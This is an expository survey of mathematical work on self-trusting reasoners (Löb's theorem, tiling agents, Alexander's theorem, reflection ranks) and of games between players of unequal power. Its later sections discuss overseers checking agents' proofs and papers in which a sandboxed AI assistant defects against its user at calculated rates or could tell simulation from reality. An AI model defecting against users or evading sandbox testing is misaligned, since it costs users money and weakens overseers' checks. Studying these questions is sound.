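The direct solution is to give the child weaker axioms than its parent has. If safety is a Π1 claim, such as "the reactor never overheats", a parent with PA+3 can approve a child with PA+2. That child can approve one with PA+1, which can approve one with PA. The agent with PA cannot approve a successor that has PA or anything stronger.

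Starting with more axioms delays the end of the line of successors but doesn't prevent it. Let PA+ω be the theory that combines all the theories PA+n. A parent with PA+ω can approve a child with PA+n for any n, but it has to choose a specific n, and after n more generations the line reaches PA. Lines that start from higher ordinals also end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

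### Attempts to get round the obstacle

One repair, letting the agent act on proofs about proofs, fails because it permits every action. Under this rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe or if PA proves that it is acceptable. From this definition, PA proves that if it proves an action acceptable, then the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the action is acceptable, whether or not it is safe.

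Another idea is an infinite sequence of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, each with axioms that express trust in the next but none that express trust in itself. If all the theories follow the same pattern, any proof in T0 becomes a proof in T1 when we raise every index by one. T0 can verify this, so its trust in T1 amounts to trust in itself, which makes it inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked the shift by having T_n trust T_{n+1} on the condition that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any given n, the theories can prove the condition by calculation, so each one trusts the next. But they cannot prove that it holds for all n, which the index-raising argument would need. Every theory in the sequence is consistent and has at least a fixed minimum strength.

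In T0, assuming that all the conditions hold leads to a contradiction by Löb's theorem. T0 therefore proves that at least one fails, and so proves the false statement that ZF is inconsistent. An AI should not acquire this belief as a side effect of trusting its successors.

Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, gives parent and child the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with these axioms:

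> If κ is greater than 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

The axioms hold trivially if κ is 0. If they hold when κ is n, everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, so the axioms also hold when κ is n + 1. By induction, they hold however large κ is. If κ is positive and the child proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps.

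The theory cannot prove that κ is positive. If it could, it would trust itself about every sentence that does not mention κ, so by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. We can see from outside that κ may be enormous, but the agent has a guarantee only for an unknown number of steps, which might be zero. It is also unclear what κ would stand for in the agent's picture of the world.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may act once it has proved some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable (□A), but it cannot infer A from this. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

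This case is easy to fix by letting □A permit the action too. But the machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, or the licence might require a proof that every number n has a certain property when the machine has proved only that each individual case is provable. In both situations the machine should be able to act, and the amended licence does not allow it.

Weaver's remedy is a new predicate, "is assertible". If a sentence holds, it is assertible. If "A or B" is assertible, then A is assertible or B is. If every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the general claim. With these and a few other axioms, the system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. From "A or □A", the machine can infer that A is assertible, and that can suffice for its licence. Weaver also proved that the licence is safe, in that the system never proves that a false arithmetical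 sentence is assertible if the underlying arithmetic is sound.

The system has no axiom stating that if A is assertible, then A is true. Such an axiom would produce a contradiction when applied to a sentence that denies its own assertibility. For similar reasons, the system gives up the law of excluded middle for claims about assertibility, so it does not assume that a sentence either is or is not assertible. Weaver's earlier systems had a weaker rule that let them infer A once they had proved that A is assertible. This system omits the rule because it would complicate the result that every theorem is assertible. The machine therefore never establishes that its assistant is right. It acts because its designers wrote a licence that accepts assertibility, relying on a soundness argument that the machine cannot complete.

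Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, showed that the obstacle affects the standard logics of knowledge used by philosophers and game theorists, as well as arithmetic. In two of these logics, S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, the usual proof of Löb's theorem works with "knows" in place of "proves". The agent then knows every sentence, including the false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, fails in a similar way because it assumes that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach offers two "Löb-safe" alternatives with weaker axioms.

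### Alexander's theorem

In the direct construction, a reasoner can trust only reasoners with weaker axioms than its own. Alexander (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, using a scale on which an agent ranks above any agent it fully endorses.

The scale consists of computable ordinals, which programs can represent. A program that prints nothing is a code for 0. A program that prints only codes for ordinals is itself a code for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those ordinals. So a program that prints only a code for 0 is a code for 1, and a program that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a code for ω, the first infinite ordinal.

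Alexander's agents have no senses and take no actions. Each is in effect a list of the sentences it knows. A machine can generate the list, every sentence on it is true, and it includes everything that follows logically from those sentences. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal coded by a program that the agent knows to be a code.

Agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows two things about B:

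- **B's truthfulness.** For every φ, A knows that if B knows φ, then φ is true.
- **B's code.** For every property that the language can express, A knows a program that lists exactly the numbers that B knows to have it.

> If A totally endorses B, then A's level is higher than B's.

The proof needs only one fact about ordinals, which it assumes all the agents know: a program that prints only codes of ordinals is itself a code of an ordinal.

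1. Since A knows B's code, A knows a program n that lists exactly the programs that B knows to be codes of ordinals.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything on this list really is such a code.
3. So A knows that n is also a code of an ordinal.
4. By definition, n represents the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal on B's list. That is B's level.
5. A's level is larger than any ordinal for which A knows a code, so it is larger than B's level.

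The converse is false, because A can have a higher level than B without endorsing B. For example, A may know a code for a very large ordinal but nothing about B. A higher level does not even mean that A knows everything B knows.

Descending sequences of ordinals are finite, so there is no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next. It follows that no agent totally endorses itself, which William Reinhardt had already proved by other means. An agent also cannot totally endorse a faster machine that knows exactly the same sentences, because the two have the same level. The ranking ignores speed, since every agent has unlimited time to compile its list.

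Alexander uses the theorem to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer presumably knows its creation's code and ensures that the creation believes no mathematical falsehoods. If so, the designer endorses the creation and ranks above it. Alexander allows an exception if two designers each write half of the program and keep their halves secret from each other.

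A much simpler exception is that a designer can know a program's code without being able to prove that its output is true. For example, an agent that accepts only PA can write a program that lists the theorems of ZFC. The program ranks above the agent, which cannot prove those theorems true. Alexander's theorem therefore limits what a reasoner can endorse much more tightly than what it can build. An intelligence explosion would be possible, but the designers would have no proof that their successors were right.

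### Chains of trust that never end

Whether a line of trusting agents has to stop depends on how much each agent needs to prove about the next. The countdown from PA+3 and Alexander's ranking both suggest, however, that every such line has to stop.

A sequence of theories can continue forever if each has to prove only that the next is consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is a computable sequence T0, T1, T2 and so on of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. They also showed that if a computable sequence consists of consistent theories containing PA, then PA cannot prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

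These chains depend on specially constructed self-referential theories. The theories that mathematicians use in practice can be ranked by consistency strength. In *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) looked for an explanation of this ranking by replacing consistency with stronger requirements, and found that the endless chains disappear.

The requirements concern sentences more complex than Π1 ones. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that…", as in "this program halts on every input". A Π3 sentence adds another "for every" at the end. Σ1, Σ2 and Σ3 sentences are similar but begin with "there is". A Π¹₁ sentence says that every set of whole numbers has some arithmetical property. A theory is Π3-sound if every Π3 sentence it proves is true, and likewise for the other classes.

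| What each theory proves about the next | Is there an endless chain? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent (equivalently, Π1-sound) | Yes, a computable one, even if all the theories are sound |
| It is Π2-sound | Yes, a computable one in which all the theories are Π2-sound |
| It is Π3-sound | No computable one, if the first theory is Π3-sound |
| It is Π¹₁-sound | None at all among Π¹₁-sound theories that contain ACA₀ |

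ACA₀ is a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. The first three rows also apply to theories based on EA, a weak fragment of PA.

In the chain for Π2-soundness, each theory has a false axiom. The axiom for T_n is that a certain fragment of PA has a proof p of a false Σ1 sentence, and that the step of adding Π2-soundness can be repeated p − n times. Each theory has one fewer repetition than the one before it. The count never reaches zero because no such proof p exists, so there is no number to count down from.

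A short argument shows that no computable chain exists for Π3-soundness. It works in EA with an extra axiom D, the sentence "some program lists an endless chain of this kind, beginning with a Π3-sound theory".

1. Take such a chain and remove T0. In what remains, each theory still proves that the next is Π3-sound. This is a true Π2 sentence.
2. A Π3-sound theory is consistent with every true Π2 sentence, so T0 is consistent with this one.
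3. T0 also proves that T1 is Π3-sound. So T0 and the Π2 sentence together imply D, with T1 as the start of the chain.
4. Therefore EA plus D is consistent.

EA plus D has just proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

This explains why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence of theories needed a false belief for each theory to trust the next. Each theory trusts the next in general, and so proves it Π3-sound. If T0 were itself Π3-sound, the sequence would be a chain of the kind that cannot exist. Albert Visser had published a similar construction in 1988, with a similar flaw. No cleverer condition could have avoided the false belief, as long as a program can list the theories.

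Because there are no endless chains, each Π¹₁-sound theory containing ACA₀ also has an ordinal called its reflection rank. This is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the theories in this class that it proves Π¹₁-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that for theories containing a somewhat stronger base, ACA₀⁺, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength based on which orderings a theory can prove free of infinite descents. Alexander's levels resemble that measure, so quite different definitions of trust lead to similar measures of the strength needed to endorse a theory.

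Łełyk and Walsh study whether a sequence that no ordinary program can list could do better, a question Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov had asked independently. They call a theory m-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π_m sentence. Ordinary consistency is the case m = 0, 1-consistency is the same as Π2-soundness, and 2-consistency is the same as Π3-soundness. An m-sequence is an infinite sequence of m-consistent theories, each of which proves the m-consistency of the next.

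The answer depends on how an arithmetical formula describes the sequence. The formula may specify each theory's axioms directly or give the number of a program that lists them. If it gives programs, the sequence is "uniform" when T_n proves that whatever program the formula assigns to n + 1 lists an m-consistent theory. The sequence is "non-uniform" when T_n proves this about the actual program, without having to use the formula.

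| Description of the sequence | m-sequences that exist | m-sequences that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | For m ≥ 0, one that is Σ_m-definable, over any suitable T containing BΣ1. For m ≥ 2, one that is Π_{m−1}-definable, over any suitable T containing BΣ_m | For m ≥ 2, any that is Σ_{m−1}-definable, over BΣ1 |
| Programs, uniform | For m ≥ 0, one that is Π_m-definable, over any suitable T containing BΣ_m | For m ≥ 2, any that is Σ_m-definable, over BΣ1 |
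| Programs, non-uniform | For m ≤ 1, one that is Σ0-definable, over EA | For m ≥ 2, any that is Σ_m-definable, over BΣ1, if each theory proves that the formula assigns some program to the next place |

"Over T" means that every theory in the sequence contains T. BΣ_m and IΣ_m are fragments of PA. A theory T with computably listable axioms is suitable if IΣ_m remains m-consistent after we add, for every x, the x-fold iterated statement that T is m-consistent. Every sound T meets this condition. The last theorem in the table is stated only for Σ1-definable sequences, but its proof covers Σ_m-definable ones.

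For m = 2, a halting oracle therefore helps if the formula specifies axioms, because a Π1-definable sequence exists and the oracle can decide which axioms belong to it. But it does not help if the formula gives programs, at least when each theory can prove that it has a successor.

A machine that writes its own successor has to compute the successor's program, so the results on computable chains are the relevant ones for real machines. They are more encouraging than the countdown from PA+3. If safety is a Π1 claim, a chain of the Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay type would in principle let an endless line of agents approve their successors, with each agent using a weaker theory than the last and all the theories having sound axioms that include PA. But the theories would have to be contrived, and PA could not prove that every agent in the line is able to approve the next. If the parent also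 needs its child to be right about Π3 claims, no such line is possible, even with contrived theories.

### Trust in degrees

People rarely ask for a proof before they rely on someone. The heuristic estimators of Christiano, Neyman and Xu always return a probability, so one of them could assign 99% to "whatever this system proves is true" and act on that. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). One step that fails is P2, which combines a proof of φ → ψ with a proof of φ to get a proof of ψ. If "believes" means "assigns at least 99%", an agent can believe both φ → ψ and φ but assign only 98% to ψ.

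How many actions such trust can cover depends on how the possible errors are correlated. Suppose a parent is 99.9% sure that each of a child's next thousand actions is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thousand are safe is about 37%. If the only doubt is whether the child's axioms are sound, that chance is still 99.9%. A general proof that the parent can trust the child would have made it unnecessary to know which case applies.

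Self-reference also causes problems for an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences. One example is the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". An agent that knew its probability was below one half would know that the sentence was true, and one that knew its probability was one half or higher would know that it was false. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed a framework in which an agent can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. This avoids the contradiction, though no computer could carry out the reasoning.

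Demski and colleagues define trust differently. For them, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They apply this definition to an agent's trust in its own later choices, assuming that the agent follows a version of updateless decision theory.

In UDT 1.1, the agent picks a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation. The first theorem is that, if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof is almost immediate, because for any self-modifying policy, another policy behaves the same without the modification. But the result does not satisfy the Vingean principle, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later choices left to trust.

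UDT 1.0 picks one response at a time, which can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. Such an agent may have good reason to modify itself. The second theorem is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, assuming these coordination failures do not occur. That comes close to assuming the conclusion.

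The third theorem reaches the same conclusion from assumptions that give the agent's reasoning about itself more of the work:

- Each modification changes exactly one response and does not trigger another modification.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway.
- The best response to one observation remains best when the agent also chooses its response to another observation optimally.
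- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will lead to.
- When the agent considers that a future choice will be the best one, it expects at least as much value as if it knew which choice that was.

Here the agent does trust choices it cannot predict. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge their weak points. They compare the last assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, proposes replacing this assumption with a condition the agent can verify internally if bounded optimality is enough, or with exploration of the environment if the agent has to be globally optimal.

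Even without that assumption, the theorem would compare options only by the agent's own expectations. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs can therefore still prefer not to modify itself. This matters more for people who have to decide whether to rely on a machine than for a machine that preserves its goals. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually also show when people would have no reason to wish an AI had been built differently, but their theorems do not yet do so.

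### What an overseer can approve in advance

An overseer that reasons in ZFC can approve in advance every arithmetical conclusion that an agent reasoning in PA will ever reach. An overseer that reasons in PA cannot do this for an agent that reasons in ZFC, or even for a much slower agent that also reasons in PA.

The overseer can check the agent's proofs as they arrive. If the agent has the same axioms and only more computation, each proof that passes lets the overseer derive the conclusion itself. Weaver's machine is in this position with its assistant. The only drawback is the time checking takes, which may be prohibitive. Weaver notes that a proof can be astronomically long even when there is a short proof that it exists. The overseer may then be able to verify that A is provable (□A) but have no way to derive A.

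If the agent has stronger axioms than the overseer, a valid proof of φ establishes for the overseer only that the agent's theory proves φ. The overseer can conclude more when φ is Π1, because PA proves that if ZFC is consistent and proves a Π1 sentence, then that sentence is true. For example, an overseer that reasons in PA and has checked a ZFC proof that a valve never opens while the pump is running can conclude that, if ZFC is consistent, the valve never opens while the pump is running. The same assumption covers every other Π1 claim the agent proves in ZFC, so the overseer has to decide only once whether to accept it. For a Π3 claim, the overseer would have to assume that ZFC is Π3-sound, which is a much stronger assumption.

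## Game theory and experiments with players of unequal computing power or depth

Players who see only each other's moves have to learn about each other over many rounds, whereas an overseer can read an agent's proofs and FairBot can read its opponent's source code. How much the players learn depends on what they can remember and compute. Game theorists have studied players with unequal memory or computing power since the 1980s, often by modelling the weaker one as a finite automaton.

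### An automaton against an unlimited player

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. In a repeated game, each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. The number of states measures the automaton's strength, because its current state is its only record of earlier rounds. Unconditional defection needs one state, while Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two.

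Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, matched an automaton against a player with no limit on memory or computation. The automaton is connected, meaning its opponent can steer it from any state to any other. They proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. Roughly, the player experiments until the automaton's behaviour is clear and then repeats the most profitable cycle of moves. The experiments don't lower the player's payoff, because only the long-run average counts.

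Without connectedness, a single experimental move could do a player permanent harm. Suppose one automaton cooperates forever if its opponent's first move is to cooperate, and defects forever otherwise. Another does the reverse. No first move is best against both, so no strategy is dominant.

A dominant strategy sounds like a pure advantage, but it makes the stronger player predictable. Whoever picks the automaton knows that the unlimited player will find the most profitable response to it, and can pick one whose most profitable response is generous. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The following automaton does it in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

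| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

An opponent who always cooperates takes the automaton through states 1, 2 and 3 and gets 0, 2 and 2, which averages 1.33. The automaton averages 2.33. Everything else the opponent could do is worse:

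- Always defecting keeps the automaton in state 1 and pays 1.
- Defecting in state 2 leads to state 4, and the opponent has to cooperate there to get out. The payoffs are 0, 3 and 0, which average 1.
- Defecting in state 3 gives 0, 2, 3 and 0, which average 1.25.

The unlimited player works this out and cooperates in every round, although the automaton defects in one round out of three. A larger automaton could defect more often and punish for longer. The unlimited player can always get 1 per round by defecting, so the automaton has to cooperate in slightly more than half the rounds to make cooperation the better choice. The automaton's average payoff can therefore approach 2.5 while the unlimited player's falls towards 1.

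### The number-writing game

Vladimir Slepnev described a one-round game in which the weaker player wins. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) presents it as a contest between a human and an agent that follows updateless decision theory and can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

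The human can't simulate the agent but has heard that the agent predicts very well. If the human writes n, the agent foresees this and does best by writing 10 − n. The human therefore writes 9, and the agent writes 1. Writing 10 would be less safe, because the agent would then get nothing no matter what it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent, as it also does in "agent simulates predictor". The human also predicts correctly, as one commenter objected in a forum discussion of the game, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, but needs to know only one general fact about the agent, that it makes the best of whatever it foresees.

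The human can do better by writing 9 even if the agent's predictions are imperfect. Suppose the agent foresees the human's number with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 then earns the human 9p dollars on average, while writing 5 earns $5, so 9 is better when p exceeds about 56%.

Other commenters compared the game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is certain not to swerve beats any opponent who can foresee this, even an omniscient one. One commenter remarked that a rock on the accelerator would also win, and another replied that a rock can't win anything because it has no preferences.

 

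The outcome is the same if an ordinary person writes 9, shows the paper and leaves the room. The advantage comes from the commitment, and being unable to respond to the opponent is one way to make a commitment believable. The discussion cites Thomas Schelling, who had pointed out that visibly removing some of one's own options is often valuable.

Weakness therefore helps the weaker side when it works as a visible commitment and the two sides' interests partly coincide. The stronger side has to learn of the commitment through simulation, experiment or prior knowledge of the weaker side. It also needs a reason to give in, which here is that $1 is better than nothing.

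One commenter asked why the agent doesn't modify itself to write 9 every time. That would help only if the human found out about the change before writing. Otherwise the human would still write 9, and both would get nothing. Visibility matters in the same way in *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2013), which studies the strategic advantages of applying one rule of thumb to many different games when an opponent may observe the rule.

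### When interests are opposed

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the stronger side has no reason to give in. Gilboa and Samet proved that in a repeated zero-sum game the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, to its security level, which is the most the automaton's side could guarantee itself if the opponent always knew its next move. In Matching Pennies, the automaton eventually loses every round, whether it aims to match or to differ.

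That result requires an unlimited opponent. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) limits the number of states in both players' automata. As both limits go to infinity, the value of a repeated zero-sum game approaches the value of a single round, even if one player's limit is a polynomial in the other's. In Matching Pennies, a player with n³ states therefore has almost no advantage over a player with n states once n is large.

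A rough calculation suggests why. The smaller player can choose 1,000 moves by tossing coins and build an automaton with 1,000 states that repeats them. An opponent with 1,000³ states can retain only about 30 bits of information about earlier rounds, too few to memorise the sequence, which would take something like 2^1,000 states.

### How long the stronger player needs to learn

Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* extends Gilboa and Samet's theorem to automata that are not connected. The stronger player needs only an "eventually dominant" strategy, which, against each automaton, does at least as well as every strategy that makes the same moves during some finite opening period, so an irreversible mistake in that period doesn't count against it. The player first steers the automaton into a connected group of states that it can never leave,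 then plays as in Gilboa and Samet's theorem.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learning can take exponentially long. Fortnow and Whang's example is an automaton with n states that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent plays a particular sequence of n − 1 moves. It then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects, and resets if the opponent cooperates. For any strategy the opponent uses, some combination will stay undiscovered for the first 2^(n−1) rounds. With 21 states, that is about a million rounds in which the opponent gets the payoff for mutual defection or worse.

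Matching Pennies has no such locks. Fortnow and Whang give a polynomial-time strategy that beats every finite automaton within a polynomial number of rounds:

1. Assume that the automaton has at most n states, starting with n = 2.
2. Play a fixed test sequence and use the replies to guess which state the automaton is in.
3. Play the moves that have won from that state before, then try one more. If heads loses, tails would have won, so either result adds a winning move to the list.
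4. If moves that won before now lose, two different states must have given the same replies to the test. Lengthen the test sequence to tell them apart.
5. Once a list of winning moves is long enough, find the cycle in it and repeat that cycle forever. If the method ever fails, double n and start again.

An automaton in the Prisoner's Dilemma can reward and punish its opponent, because the most the opponent can get in a round depends on whether the automaton cooperates. It cannot do this in Matching Pennies, where an opponent who knows its next move can get 1 whatever that move is.

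The contrast is sharper when the weaker player can use any polynomial-time program. In Matching Pennies, the stronger player can eventually win every round by process of elimination, as Hibbard's predictor does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang constructed a polynomial-time player that no computable opponent can play well against, however much time the opponent has.

This player divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase it takes one program and one running time, and checks whether that program would have produced a certain earlier move of the opponent's in exactly that many steps. If so, the player defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates. The check takes little time compared with the length of the phase. A computable opponent runs some program, so the check succeeds repeatedly. With Fortnow and Whang's payoffs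 of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this keeps the opponent's long-run payoff to at most 2.5. An opponent with a halting oracle could average 4 by choosing moves that never match.

| Weaker player's strategies | Stronger player in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Stronger player in Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Has an eventually dominant strategy, which may need exponentially many rounds | Has a dominant strategy that needs polynomially many rounds |
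| Any polynomial-time program | Has no computable strategy that is close to optimal against all of them | Has a computable dominant strategy |

Randomising helps the weaker side even in Matching Pennies. Fortnow and Whang describe a coin-tossing automaton against which an opponent averages 1 − 2^−k by playing tails k times and then heads forever. A larger k always gives a higher average, but an opponent who never switches to heads gets −1, so the opponent has no best strategy.

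### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can choose to give up some payoff to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble gains $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect, so she declines.

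Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, Bobble, in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect. In the equilibrium that helps them both, Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble, which defects 7% of the time. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

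When simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice simulates just as often as before. At a price of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time, and Alice still simulates five times out of six because at that frequency Bobble gains nothing by defecting.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The proof assumes that when the simulator has several equally good replies, the choice among them doesn't affect the other player. The old equilibrium, in which Alice (the player who can simulate) walks away, can survive alongside the new one.

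In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the simulator. In other games it can help only the simulated player, as in this example, where the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better by playing left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. If the other player expects to be simulated, playing right is better, because the simulator will respond with up. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

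The simulator loses here even if simulation is free and voluntary. The old outcome is still an equilibrium, but it is fragile because the simulator would rather simulate if there were any chance that the other player would choose right. The simulator would be better off if everyone knew that it could not simulate.

Simulation can also harm both sides. Suppose two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them would then protect his share with a four-letter password, which his partner wouldn't try to guess because a wrong guess means prison. But if she can simulate him cheaply, she can learn the password and take the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing.

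These results assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real game, and that it will run the code it supplies. Kovařík and colleagues note that the first assumption may become harder to satisfy as AI agents grow more capable.

### Simulating a player who randomises

Alice's sandbox reveals exactly what the assistant will do, unless the assistant uses randomness that she can't predict, in which case she learns only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that such randomness can remove the whole benefit of simulation.

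In one version of the game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. Cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection transfers her money to Bob, and simulating the robot beforehand costs Alice $2,000. Bob might submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time is better for him, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to about 83.5%. At that rate, trusting the robot gains Alice only $200 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of simulating it. She therefore has no reason to simulate the robot, or to trust Bob without doing so.

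Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose a more secure arrangement reduces each side's gain from cooperation to $10,000 and her possible loss to $25,000, and the robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to partial trust, which costs Bob money. In equilibrium, he therefore usually submits a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, but about 8% of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice either simulates or trusts him partially without simulating, and she gains about $3,400 on average.

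The robot must be unable to see the simulator's move before it acts. Kovařík and colleagues proved that if the simulated player can see that move first, learning only the probabilities never produces an equilibrium that is better for both players. They also found cases where both do better when the simulator learns less. In the business example, if the password is random, a partner who learns only the probabilities can't steal anything, so the business can go ahead.

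### How deeply people reason about each other

Experiments with people usually measure strength as depth of reasoning. In the level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

In a standard test, each member of a group guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) explains that random guesses average 50, so a level 1 player guesses 33, a level 2 player guesses 22 and a level 3 player guesses 15. Unlimited reasoning leads to the equilibrium of 0. Most people guess at level 1 or 2. Someone who guesses 0 against them loses, because the winning number is about 22 if everyone else guesses 33.

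A player may show a low level of reasoning because they can't reason further or because they don't expect others to. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, tried to separate these two explanations. They adapted Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's 11–20 game, in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that Arad and Rubinstein explained their own results by a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and random choices. Alaoui and Penta added a bonus of 10 each for a tie, so that the chain of best responses runs from 20 down to 11 and stops there.

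Their subjects were 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. Half of the sessions grouped students by degree (mathematics and sciences, or humanities), and the other half by whether they scored high or low on a test of logic puzzles. Each student played against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. In a third treatment, they played against a number that a student with the other label had chosen when facing someone who shared that student's label. Everyone also played versions with a bonus of 80. The table gives the average requests, and a lower request means more steps of reasoning.

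| Student's label | Opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences or high score | Same label | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Sciences or high score | Other label | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Sciences or high score | Other label, facing its own label | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low score | Same label | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low score | Other label | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low score | Other label, facing its own label | 16.9 | 15.5 |

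With the smaller bonus, students in the sciences or high-score group used fewer steps against opponents they presumably considered less sophisticated. The difference between 17.3 and 17.7 is significant only at the 10% level, but the difference between 17.3 and 18.0 is significant at 1%. The other group didn't adjust to its opponents. This fits Alaoui and Penta's theory if these students didn't think their own group much weaker than themselves, because in the theory people facing a stronger reasoner go as far as they can.

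Raising the bonus had a larger and more consistent effect, lowering the average request in all six comparisons. With the higher bonus, students also no longer clearly adjusted their requests to their opponent. Alaoui and Penta suggest that, once enough money was at stake, the sciences and high-score students expected the others to reason about as well as they did.

The requests don't show who reasoned better. The humanities and low-score students went further down the chain on average, but going further didn't necessarily earn more. The equilibrium request of 11 earned the least in nearly every treatment, while requests of 17 and 18 earned the most.

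Being predictable brings no advantage in this game. If a player is known to request 19, the opponent can request 18 and earn the bonus, while the predictable player gets 19. In the number-writing game, by contrast, the best response to a predictable demand is to concede.

### Language models at different depths

Researchers now use the same games to test language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models reason at higher levels, but that each model's level depends on the type of game and stays the same from round to round. Such a model would be easy to exploit in a guessing game, where an opponent only has to reason one level higher, though its rigidity could work as a commitment in a bargaining game.

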